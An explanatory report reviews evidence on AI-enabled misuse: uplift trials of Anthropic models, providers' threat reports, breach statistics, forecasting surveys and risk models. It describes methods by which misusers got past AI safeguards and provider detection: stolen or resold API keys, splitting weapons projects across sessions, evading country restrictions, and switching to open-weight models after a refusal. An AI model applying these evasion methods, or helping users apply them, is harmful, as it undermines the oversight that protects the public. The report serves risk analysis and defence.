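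### Trials with 2026 models

Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of beginners using 2026 models. The closest evidence is from Anthropic's small trials, in which people with doctorates worked on paper rather than in a laboratory. Anthropic was testing its own products, though outside experts graded some of the work.

In the first of these trials, which Anthropic reported in April 2026, biologists without weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for producing a virus that is difficult to make. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

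| Who wrote the protocol | Number of protocols | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The people with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a comparison group of six who had only the internet. But no protocol was complete, and even the best contained two critical errors. A protocol with four critical errors fails just as one with six does, so the improvement would help an attacker only if someone could find and correct the remaining errors. Users of the older Opus 4.5 also did better than users of Opus 4.6, probably because the groups were small and the Opus 4.5 users had an extra day to spread their work over.

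In June, Anthropic reported several exercises with the stronger Mythos 5. Seven chemists who had the model did significantly better at a weapons-planning exercise than three who had only the internet. In another exercise, five teams of three planned a biological catastrophe on paper, and every plan still had critical gaps.

In one defensive exercise, six biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using AI, designed ways to protect a crop from an imaginary disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were generalists. Two of the generalist pairs outperformed all three specialist pairs. The pairs finished their plans in 16 hours, and graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

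This suggests that AI can make up for missing specialist knowledge, but it does not measure uplift. All six pairs had AI, so graders could only estimate the time saved. With so few pairs, the ranking could easily have come out differently.

MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, urges Anthropic to run larger trials with people. It also notes that the company already treats several of its models as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. None of the trials described here has demonstrated such help in a laboratory. Adding safeguards early can still be reasonable, because people may have been using a model for months by the time a trial finds a large effect.

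### How much of a barrier tacit knowledge is

The trials bear on an older argument about whether would-be attackers' inexperience protects the public. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), Brent and McKelvey argued that models could already guide motivated users to biological weapons, citing examples of what the models could explain. Sceptics reply that explanations don't teach anyone to do laboratory work.

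*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the sceptics group very different skills together as "tacit knowledge". Simple manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it. Learning to carry out a whole procedure reliably, or to recognise common faults, takes weeks to months. Learning to diagnose a failure that no manual describes takes years. The paper accepts that this expert judgement is a real barrier, but argues that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic skills, which very many people have. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022.

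The Active Site trial partly supports them. More than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells within eight weeks, although specialists had expected this to be difficult without a teacher. However, only nine of the 153 participants completed the three core tasks, and most of the graduates Jia and colleagues count had teachers to correct them. Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme failed even though the group had trained scientists, money and years to work.

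The disagreement depends mostly on whether the simplest route needs only basic skills. Outsiders can hardly check that, because a convincing demonstration would amount to instructions for a weapon. If basic skills are enough, they were already common, so AI adds less than many people fear, but the danger was greater all along. If a weapon also requires expert judgement, AI could matter more in future, because a diagnosis is much easier for a model to put into words than a feel for handling equipment. The reanalysis of the Active Site trial shows that the models of 2025 were often bad at giving diagnostic advice and that newer ones are better.

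### Whether help for experts matters more

Another objection is that the large trials studied the wrong people. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI will make experts dangerous before it makes novices dangerous, because experts have less left to learn. If so, a trial that finds no effect on novices could be falsely reassuring.

A simple calculation supports the objection. A hypothetical project has five independent steps, and at each one a novice has a 50 per cent chance of success and an expert has a 90 per cent chance. If AI adds 5 percentage points at every step, the novice's chance of finishing rises from about 3 to 5 per cent, and the expert's from 59 to 77 per cent. On these invented figures, AI produces more extra successes among novices than among experts only if novices make more than about ten times as many attempts.

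They might, because there are far more novices than experts, though Aum Shinrikyo's chemists show that experts sometimes make attempts too.

The example also assumes that AI helps both groups equally at each step, but the evidence for this is mixed. In the hacking trial, the novices' estimated gain was larger. Several of the experts who examined Mythos Preview for Anthropic thought it helped users most in the areas they knew least about, though one warned that people may just be worse at noticing errors outside their own field. But after the exercises with Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that users with more expertise benefited more from the model.

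No published trial appears to have tested experienced biologists doing laboratory work with AI. The METR article calls for researchers to start piloting such trials now, but explains that they will be harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit, success is hard to define when the work is new, and the results could be dangerous to publish.

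## Misuse observed in deployed systems

Providers of hosted AI models can see what customers try to do with them, because every request passes through the providers' computers. Since early 2024, OpenAI has published accounts of misuse it stopped, and Anthropic has done so since 2025. These accounts are the most direct evidence of how malicious actors use AI, whereas trials show what volunteers can do on tasks that researchers set. However, the accounts cover only people whom the companies caught and chose to write about.

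### How providers find misuse

Automated classifiers find some malicious users. In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application about a dangerous virus, and Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists. The company's investigators also look for suspicious activity themselves, and they found several weapons projects this way. Other cases begin with a tip. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group Wagner, alerted Anthropic to someone using Claude to write pro-Russian material for a radio station in the Central African Republic.

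An AI provider may notice a propaganda campaign while somebody is still planning it, whereas a social media company usually sees it only once the posts are circulating. But the provider can't track the material after the customer copies it elsewhere, so Anthropic relies on public sources and other companies' data to find out whether it reached anyone. In one case, a French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles, most of which drew little visible response.

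The companies mostly publish case studies, in which they explain who they think was responsible, what the person used the model for and what harm resulted. They may add technical traces, such as web addresses, that help others recognise the same group. Anthropic's report of September 2026 covers hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and distillation. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases and says they are not typical, so they don't show which kind of misuse is most common.

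Only one case, of distillation, involved Fable or Mythos. This is only weak evidence that the stronger safeguards on those models work, because few people had access to Mythos, and Fable came out in June, near the end of the period.

### The study of 832 banned accounts

Anthropic has more systematic data on hacking. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 of the accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts whose activity they knew well enough to match to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, and recorded 13,873 uses of those methods.

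| What users had AI help with | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening a target's defences | 54.9% |
| Moving through a network after breaking in | 6.5% |

*What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Anthropic's summary of its study, gives writing malware as the main example of attack preparation. Far fewer users had AI help them move through a network. Most attackers may still have done that part themselves. But Anthropic may also have missed more of the people who used Claude at that stage, because a command inside a network may look like a system administrator's ordinary work, while a request to write malware is easier to recognise.

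Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of three parts: how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed to the harm they wanted, and how much damage they did or could have done. Expected harm is a product rather than a sum, so it can fall to zero when one factor is missing.

Guru and colleagues wanted to know which users deserved attention, so they added the components of each user's risk score instead of multiplying them. Multiplication could give a zero to someone who had written working malware but had no known victim, or to a beginner who had no harmful intent but accidentally made a self-spreading attack program. Addition gives both a positive score. The score is not a probability of harm, and a medium-risk account may belong to someone who did no damage.

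The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 per cent in the first six months of the study to 56.1 per cent in the next six. If about half the accounts came from each period, chance alone would almost never produce so large a difference.

However, the higher-risk share of banned accounts could also rise because of a change in which users Anthropic caught. Suppose a third of malicious users were higher-risk throughout the year, and Anthropic was at first equally likely to catch higher-risk and lower-risk users. If it then became two and a half times as likely to catch a higher-risk user as a lower-risk one, the higher-risk share of banned accounts would rise from a third to about 56 per cent. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed to the observed rise.

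Use of AI to find valid accounts inside a compromised system rose by 8.9 per cent, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6 per cent. This is consistent with a real shift towards live attacks, but a change in detection could also explain it, because the figures come from the same selected accounts.

The number of methods someone uses is now a poor indicator of their skill. The least skilled users had AI help with about 16 methods on average, and the most skilled with about 20. This finding depends less on changes in detection than trends over time do, because it compares users with one another. A state-sponsored spying campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025 got the maximum score of 100 with only 30 methods, about the same number as each of dozens of medium-risk users. Its operators stood out because they had built software that let Claude carry out one stage of an attack after another with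 little human help.

### A hacker with stolen access

In spring 2026, according to the September report, a French-speaking hacker acting alone used Claude against European political parties, news organisations and think tanks. For a month, the hacker used stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model and bill the customer for it.

AI agents did much of the search for weaknesses. The hacker got inside at least 14 of the 42 targets that Anthropic tracked. One theft, from a platform for managing political campaigns, yielded about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The hacker combined stolen data with older leaks to build a search service on the dark web, where people could look up supporters of the targeted movement by name.

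Anthropic thinks a campaign like this would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. That is plausible, because one person built and ran all of it. But nobody knows what the same hacker would have achieved without AI, and hackers who fail even with AI are less likely to appear in a threat report. The case does show that someone could do serious damage with models weaker than Anthropic's best, despite the models' safeguards.

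Criminals can sell stolen keys to AI services, or use them to run attacks at the owner's expense and hide among the owner's legitimate requests. One extortion group took an AI key from a victim and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Another group advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly gave its customers a different model, and stole their Anthropic login details to sell to other resellers.

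The number of accounts is also a poor measure of the number of people, because access is resold and stolen. One reseller's account carried requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers within days, while a hacker with several stolen keys can look like several companies. The 832 banned accounts may therefore represent more or fewer than 832 people. A ban also doesn't necessarily stop someone for long. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the platform for life scientists, the platform's operator regained access within days.

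### Five biology cases

The September report also describes five cases of research that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic knew of no other company that had published evidence of this kind from its own platform. It withheld the technical details and the names of the institutions and countries.

| Subject of the research | Legitimate use | Reason for concern | Help from Claude |
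|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | Vaccines and treatments | Could make the virus more harmful; planned at a military institute | Filter blocked the grant application; Claude later edited related documents |
| Bird flu in mammals | Early warning of dangerous natural strains | Could help someone create a pandemic strain | Weeks of help from older, weaker models |
| Orthopoxviruses, which include smallpox | Weakening the virus | Could also help someone preserve or increase its harmfulness | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour |
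| Animal venoms | Painkillers and other medicines | Could also yield paralysing agents | Mostly unrestricted |
| Redesigned toxins | Medicines | State programme; researcher kept the substances' identities vague | Mostly unrestricted |

These cases show that scientists doing sensitive work want American models enough to break the rules on access. They don't establish misuse in the sense of a deliberate attempt to hurt people, and Anthropic writes, "We do not assert that they intended harm."

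All five cases involved users who got around Anthropic's restrictions on certain countries. Evading these restrictions is weak evidence of hostile intent, because a cancer researcher in a blocked country has the same reason to hide their location as a weapons scientist. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found roughly 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

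The researcher who redesigned toxins asked Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague. Someone hiding a weapons programme might ask for this, but so might a scientist protecting unpublished work.

Even an honest scientist may not know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research. A model could have processed everything they wrote and not detected the programme's purpose.

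Intent is hard to judge in other fields too. In April 2026, a Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, and these personas talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The studio advertised its service as fully human and charged users to keep talking. Its instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, because the deception was in the advertising and billing.

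A Russian purchasing manager asked Claude for supplier lists, price requests and tender documents, all of which are routine office documents. But the manager also had Claude write briefings that described the work as a way to evade European trade controls. Other users split weapons projects across many sessions so that no single conversation would reveal the goal.

People who openly state a harmful aim are much easier to catch, but Anthropic considers their openness a sign that they are not very sophisticated. Its records may therefore overrepresent careless amateurs compared with capable professionals.

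Anthropic concludes that filters alone cannot separate good from bad uses of advanced biology, and that trusted access is the only safe way to offer such abilities. Knowing a customer's employer and project would help. But in a case like the chikungunya application, which named civilian researchers but planned the work at a military institute, a provider would still have to decide whether to trust the institute.

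### AI alongside ordinary tools

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, published in February 2026, found that malicious actors typically combined AI with websites, social media accounts and other familiar tools. Some used different AI models for different parts of the same operation.

In October 2025 a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who later became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. Later that month the person asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The person claimed that colleagues were running open-weight models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, on their own computers, but OpenAI could not confirm this.

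The refusal denied the campaign one tool, but the campaign continued. OpenAI learned this only because the user came back to have a report edited. If the user had been more careful and stayed away, OpenAI might have counted the refusal as a success.

The campaign seems to have had little effect. The posts against Takaichi that OpenAI found attracted almost no response. In another update, the user recorded that their unit had made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (less than 0.3 per cent) had received more than 300 shares or comments.

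A member of a Russian network asked ChatGPT for seven social media posts in a single request, and OpenAI found six of them on X under different accounts. The most viewed post had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. In this rough comparison, the accounts' existing audiences probably mattered far more than the AI-written text.

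OpenAI's later cases fit this pattern. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes a fake research centre that Russian operatives ran in Latin America. Local employees, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for, produced much of its research themselves. The operatives used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, and some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt official denials. The Iranian operation invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles, but its AI-written comments on social media attracted little attention. OpenAI thought both operations closely resembled influence operations from before AI.

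Anthropic found bigger changes in hacking, perhaps because AI can do more of that work. Much of a hacker's work is searching, coding and sorting data on a computer, whereas a model that writes posts can't make people read them. Fraud falls between the two. OpenAI describes a romance scam in Cambodia that probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. The scam used a chatbot to flirt with victims but also depended on paid advertisements and human staff. The estimate came mainly from what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, and OpenAI could not verify it.

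### Evidence from victims in autumn 2026

Security agencies learn about attacks from the organisations that suffer them, so they can notice misuse that no AI provider has seen. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had observed a marked rise in these attacks since September. Attackers were using software that lets AI agents carry out attacks, much of it originally made for security testing. They combined it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

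The NCSC found that these tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The attackers did not exploit any new kinds of weakness, and good security practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency saw. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups are using the most prominent of the tools.

The NCSC's warning supports Anthropic's account, because the NCSC reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point. Both found attackers working faster with familiar methods and using resold access. But the warning does not include the number of attacks. Although the tools are noisy and therefore easy to detect, a quieter AI-assisted attack may look like a human one.

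The timing of the rise is uncertain too. Three weeks before the NCSC's warning, Martin (2026) wrote in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the number of software flaws coming to light. Victims may have been slow to report attacks from September and October, or investigators may have become better at recognising the tools.

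Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives figures from Japan's privacy regulator for breaches involving unauthorised access.

| Period | Breaches reported | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10 |
| First half of October 2026 | 830 | More than 50 |

The true numbers are probably higher, because the regulator's figures exclude financial and telecommunications companies. A fivefold rise between September and October is too large to dismiss as ordinary variation, but its cause is less clear. *Double Trouble* (2026), an article by the staff of Nippon.com, attributes many of the attacks to AI tools, while Xinhua's report of the same figures does not mention AI.

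One attack can also lead to many breach reports. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) reports a surge in breaches through outside suppliers, and a supplier may hold data for many companies. In a case Anthropic investigated, a criminal broke into one software provider and took data from roughly 200 of its customers. If each customer had reported a breach in Japan, the break-in would have accounted for almost a quarter of the October total.

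### What the records leave out

If a provider has *N* malicious users and catches a share *d* of them, it will ban about *N* × *d* users. Anyone who sees only the number of bans can't tell whether *N* or *d* has changed. The figures below are invented.

| Malicious users | Share caught | Bans |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| 500 | 40% | 200 |

Each row after the first has twice as many bans as the first, but the number of malicious users is the same in one, twice as high in another and half as high in the last.

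People who run open-weight models on their own computers don't appear in any provider's records. If hosted models become harder to misuse, some malicious users will switch to open ones, and the number of bans could fall while misuse grows. The NCSC's finding about cheap open models suggests that malicious users of these models already matter, but nobody knows how many there are.

Providers also decide which cases to publish. They have good reasons to withhold some, such as protecting an investigation or keeping dangerous details secret, but they also have commercial interests. A dramatic case can make a company look vigilant or support the policies it favours, while a serious failure to catch someone could embarrass it. Anthropic's reports contain awkward facts, including that Claude drafted the orthopoxvirus application, but outsiders can't check what the company left out.

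A provider could estimate what share of malicious accounts it catches by hiring testers to imitate malicious users without telling its investigators. If the investigators found 50 of 200 staged accounts, the catch rate would be about 25 per cent, and 1,000 real bans would suggest around 4,000 malicious accounts. That total would be too low if real attackers hid better than the testers.

A provider could distinguish a change in users from a change in detection by applying one fixed set of detectors to random samples of traffic from different months. Guru and colleagues' result would be much more convincing if the higher-risk share also rose across these samples. The provider would have to keep some customers' conversations for longer, which would reduce those customers' privacy.

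Two providers could also estimate the total number of operations by comparing the ones they have found. If one knows of *a* operations, the other knows of *b*, and *m* appear on both lists, the total is roughly *ab*/*m*. With lists of 100 and 80 and an overlap of 20, the estimate would be 400 operations, 240 of which neither provider had found. The method assumes that the providers find operations independently. In practice they share tips, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out any group that uses only open-weight models.

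Evidence about those groups would have to come from victims, security firms and police. Breach reports could state whether investigators found signs of AI use and whether the attack came through a supplier, so that analysts could count each attack once. Police who seize an attacker's computer could record which models were on it and whether anyone had removed their safeguards.

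## Forecasts and expert judgement

No known attacker has caused an epidemic with the help of AI, so there is no past rate to use in estimating the future risk. Computer security has a similar problem, and *AI-Driven Cyberattack Risks* (Helgeland et al.) draws on expert opinion because traditional risk assessment can't fully anticipate how attacks will change. Researchers who study catastrophic misuse often go further and ask people for probabilities. Forecasters must then consider things that no experiment measures, such as how many people would attempt an attack.

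### How a forecasting survey works

Organisers of forecasting surveys have to define an event so exactly that people who disagree about AI will later agree on whether it happened. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs and studies such surveys, asked its panel when the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50 per cent chance of this by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Under the rules in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the order didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models.

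Once the outcome is clear, the organisers can score the forecasts. A common measure for yes-or-no events is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and forecasters minimise their expected score by reporting the probability they believe. For example, someone who believes that an event has a 20 per cent chance can expect a score of 0.16 by forecasting 20 per cent, 0.20 by forecasting 0 per cent and 0.25 by forecasting 50 per cent. For quantities such as a success rate, forecasters can give a range, and ranges score better when they are narrow and close to the result.

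### Predicting the laboratory trial

In the Active Site trial, beginners attempted laboratory tasks with or without AI, which meant forecasts could be checked against measured results. Before the results were in, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, as Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

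The median forecast was that 27 per cent of the novices with AI would complete the three core tasks, but only four of the 77 (5.2 per cent) did. Superforecasters came closest, with a median of 16 per cent, and virologists were furthest off, with 40 per cent. The virologists also expected 30 per cent of the novices without AI to succeed, compared with an actual 6.6 per cent. They overestimated how much AI would help and underestimated how hard the work was for beginners, perhaps because people who have done a procedure for years forget what it was like to learn it.

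The ranking of the three groups is only moderately certain. When Parry and colleagues resampled the forecasters at random, the order stayed the same in more than three-quarters of the samples, but all the forecasts concerned one trial. Forecasters also do not always overestimate what AI can do. Parry and colleagues note that models' scores on standard tests have risen faster than most forecasters expected.

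After learning the result, the forecasters predicted that 7 per cent of novices with AI would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030. A single repeat would test these forecasts only roughly, because even if the true rate were exactly 7 per cent, a group of 77 could easily have anywhere from one to ten successes.

### From a laboratory result to an outbreak

The survey's forecasters also estimated the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3 per cent before they knew the trial's result and 0.2 per cent afterwards. Of the 65 people who answered both times, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it.

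"Human-caused" included accidents such as a laboratory leak, so the 0.3 per cent is not an estimate of misuse alone. The share that comes from deliberate attacks is unknown.

The forecasters also said how they would react if the trial were repeated with newer models. The middle row below represents a fivefold uplift, assuming that 5 per cent of novices without AI would succeed.

| Assumed success rate of novices with AI | Median chance of an outbreak |
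|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

A fivefold increase in novices' laboratory success rate roughly doubled the forecast risk. The risk should have risen fivefold too if novices with AI were the only source of danger and everything else stayed the same. The three medians lie close to a straight line, 0.2 + 0.02*s*, where *s* is the success rate in per cent. This suggests that about two-thirds of the original 0.3 per cent would remain even if no novice could do the work, which would make sense if most of the danger comes from accidents and from people who already have the skills.

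The trial's surprising result changed the forecasts of an outbreak only slightly, partly because it informed just one of the factors in expected harm. The forecasters made a much larger cut to their estimates of whether novices could build a complete virus. But an outbreak also depends on whether anyone tries, whether they can get the materials and whether the pathogen spreads. The trial provided no evidence on these factors, so estimates of them still rest on judgement.

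The forecasters also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the chance of an outbreak at 0.005 per cent or less, and a quarter put it at 1 per cent or more, at least 200 times higher. The 15 people who had predicted the laboratory trial most accurately were nearly as divided, with the middle half of their answers running from 0.01 to 0.725 per cent.

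### Why surveys give such different numbers

Surveys differ in the harm they ask about, the period they cover and the causes they include. The table compares four estimates.

| Who answered | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists | Human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 2028 | 0.3%, later 0.2% |
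| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel | AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By the end of 2050 | 62% |
| The same expert panel | AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2030 | 0.08% if AI progress is slow, 1% if rapid |
| 272 AI experts | Catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities | Late 2025 to late 2030 | 21.5% |

The Forecasting Research Institute found that its respondents mostly expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Deliberate weaponisation of AI was in a lower tier, alongside transport accidents, so the 62 per cent is not a forecast of terrorism.

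The last estimate comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The estimate's category covers malicious people, AI systems with harmful aims of their own, and plain failures. The experts assumed that companies and governments would add no new protections against AI risks. The definition of a catastrophe includes more than a million deaths, according to PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*.

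A 21.5 per cent chance over five years, spread evenly, is about 4.7 per cent a year, or about 16 times the 0.3 per cent for an outbreak. The broader range of causes may explain some of the gap, but the experts in the Delphi study also seem to have given high probabilities too readily. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. If those risks were independent, the chance that at least one would become catastrophic by late 2030 would be at least 85 per cent. The risks overlap, so the implied total is lower, but most of the experts would probably still have given a lower figure if asked for the total directly.

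### A pre-mortem on an AI-enabled attack

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out how it could have happened. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee and colleagues published in October 2026, applies this method to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It contains two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions.

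Casper and his co-authors argue that specific mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack. Earlier evidence suggests that a developer might publish a model's weights without testing how the model behaves after hostile fine-tuning, a hosting site might leave dangerous versions online, and a government might leave safety testing voluntary. Each could have made the attack harder, so blaming only the last one to act would miss much of the problem.

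In an interview with Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Casper defines a major attack as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. These thresholds match those in some AI laws. He predicts that the attackers will probably use either an open-weight model or a leading closed model with poor safeguards.

The evidence on tampering supports the part of this prediction about open-weight models. The part about closed models is harder to test, because any safeguards that failed to stop a massacre will look poor afterwards. A proper test would require setting a standard for safeguards in advance, such as how long expert testers need to find a universal jailbreak.

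Casper hopes the exercise will either help prevent an attack or make the public discussion afterwards better informed. A better-informed discussion has some value even if the predictions fail. Ryan Brobst warned in Breaking Defense (2026) that a major AI-enabled attack could lead to unpredictable and heavy-handed regulation, which is more likely if nobody has considered the options beforehand. But scenarios also have to lead to preparations, and *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) argues that existing ones go underused because nobody combines them into a list of what governments must be able to do.

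### Putting a price on imagined disasters

Casper's team describes how an attack might happen. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) also want to know how likely each scenario is and how much it would cost. They worry about what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that the worst thing that has happened is the worst that can happen.

One proposal for AI is modelled on an American insurance programme for terrorism. In that programme, the government sends insurers a description of an imaginary attack, such as a radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, and asks what they would have to pay. For AI, one team would write detailed scenarios, and a separate group of underwriters, who price risks for insurers, would estimate the probability and loss for each. An agency would combine the results, publish them and commission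 the next scenario.

If disaster *k* happens λ*ₖ* times a year on average and costs ξ*ₖ* each time, the expected annual loss is the sum of λ*ₖ*ξ*ₖ* over all disasters. An analyst who relies only on history, and has a probability π*ₖ* of thinking of disaster *k* unaided, will on average leave out (1 − π*ₖ*)λ*ₖ*ξ*ₖ* for each disaster that hasn't happened yet. For example, a hypothetical attack that would cost $40 billion and has a 1 in 200 chance of happening each year has an expected cost of $200 million a year. An analyst with a 25 per cent chance of thinking of it would leave out $150 million a year on average.

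The most attractive part of the idea is that different people write the scenarios and underwrite them. A writer wants a gripping story, and an underwriter who didn't write it can more easily call it far-fetched. Carpenter and colleagues also want scenarios to include a point at which someone could have stopped the disaster, so that the exercise suggests defences as well as prices.

The terrorism programme is a weaker precedent than it looks, because it mainly asks insurers how much an attack would cost. Insurers know the value of the buildings on a street, but have no comparable records of how often people attempt AI-assisted attacks. The mathematical case for the method also depends on underwriters' errors about losses averaging out to zero, and more rounds won't remove a mistake that everyone makes. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that an imagined disaster can't be checked against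 reality and that writers may favour scenarios like those they already know.

Detailed attack scenarios are also hard to price. The chance of a bomb at one named corner at one stated hour is practically zero, so underwriters have to price a broader class of attacks that the scenario represents. If two scenarios represent overlapping classes, adding their costs counts some attacks twice. Malicious actors could also learn from published scenarios. Even so, Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, urges the federal government to price scenarios for the most severe AI risks.

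### Tiny probabilities, shared sources and vivid stories

Scoring does little to improve forecasts of very rare events. If 2028 passes without a large outbreak, a forecast of 0.2 per cent will get a Brier score of 0.000004 and one of 0.7 per cent will get 0.000049. Both scores are almost perfect, although the second forecaster thought the danger was more than three times as great. Even a century without an outbreak would favour the lower forecast by less than two to one, because it would have an 82 per cent chance of happening if the annual risk were 0.2 per cent and a 50 per cent chance if it were 0.7 per cent.

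Adding more experts helps little if they read the same papers and talk to the same people. When the errors of *n* experts have a pairwise correlation of ρ, averaging their answers is only as good as averaging *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With an illustrative correlation of 0.3, 77 experts are equivalent to about 3.2 independent experts, and 272 to about 3.3. Agreement can mislead for the same reason. The outbreak forecasts moved much closer together after people had seen the trial's result and one another's answers, but they could have converged on a shared mistake.

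A vivid story can also make an attack seem more likely than it is. Each extra detail makes the story more convincing but less likely, because one more thing has to happen. Glazzard and colleagues complained in CTC Sentinel (2026) that speculative worst cases often shape expectations about terrorists' use of technology more than demonstrated use does. Their objection applies to scenario writing in general, though demonstrated use can't reveal a new kind of attack before it happens.

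### Why use the numbers at all

Defenders of forecasting reply that a developer who releases a model has judged the added risk acceptable, whether or not anyone has put a number on it. A stated probability at least lets other people see the assumption behind that decision and dispute it. Quantitative risk models also need such estimates where measurements are missing.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) uses phrases such as "likely or probable" and "realistic possibility", instead of numbers, to rate whether AI will increase terrorists' attempts, their success and the severity of their attacks. This avoids false precision, but readers can't multiply the phrases together, and a "likely" increase could be large or trivial. A wide numerical range would express the same doubt and still allow a calculation.

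Calculating expected harm with equal weight on every forecaster requires the mean probability, which a few high answers can raise well above the median. The spread of answers in the first outbreak survey implies that the mean was at least 0.33 per cent, and it could have been several times higher. A government that looked only at the median might therefore spend too little on prevention.

Forecasters can also predict more frequent events, so that their accuracy can be checked much sooner. The laboratory trial showed within months that the virologists had overestimated novices. Cybercrime forecasts can be checked against the losses people report to the FBI, which came to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress through 2030 is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. A figure of $60 billion would show that both forecasts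 were far too low, but $28 billion would leave it unclear whether progress was slow or rapid.

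## Risk models and thresholds for release

A risk model breaks a long chain of events into parts, whereas a forecast gives a single probability for the whole chain. The modelers estimate each part from the best evidence for it, which may be a crime survey, a hacking test or an expert's guess. Developers and lawmakers can then compare the result with a limit they chose beforehand.

### The expected-harm formula

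For one type of attack, the expected harm in a year is

*E* = *N* × *P* × *h*

where *N* is the number of attempts, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the average harm from a success. Most attacks have several steps. If every step has to succeed, *P* is the product of the chances for each step:

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ

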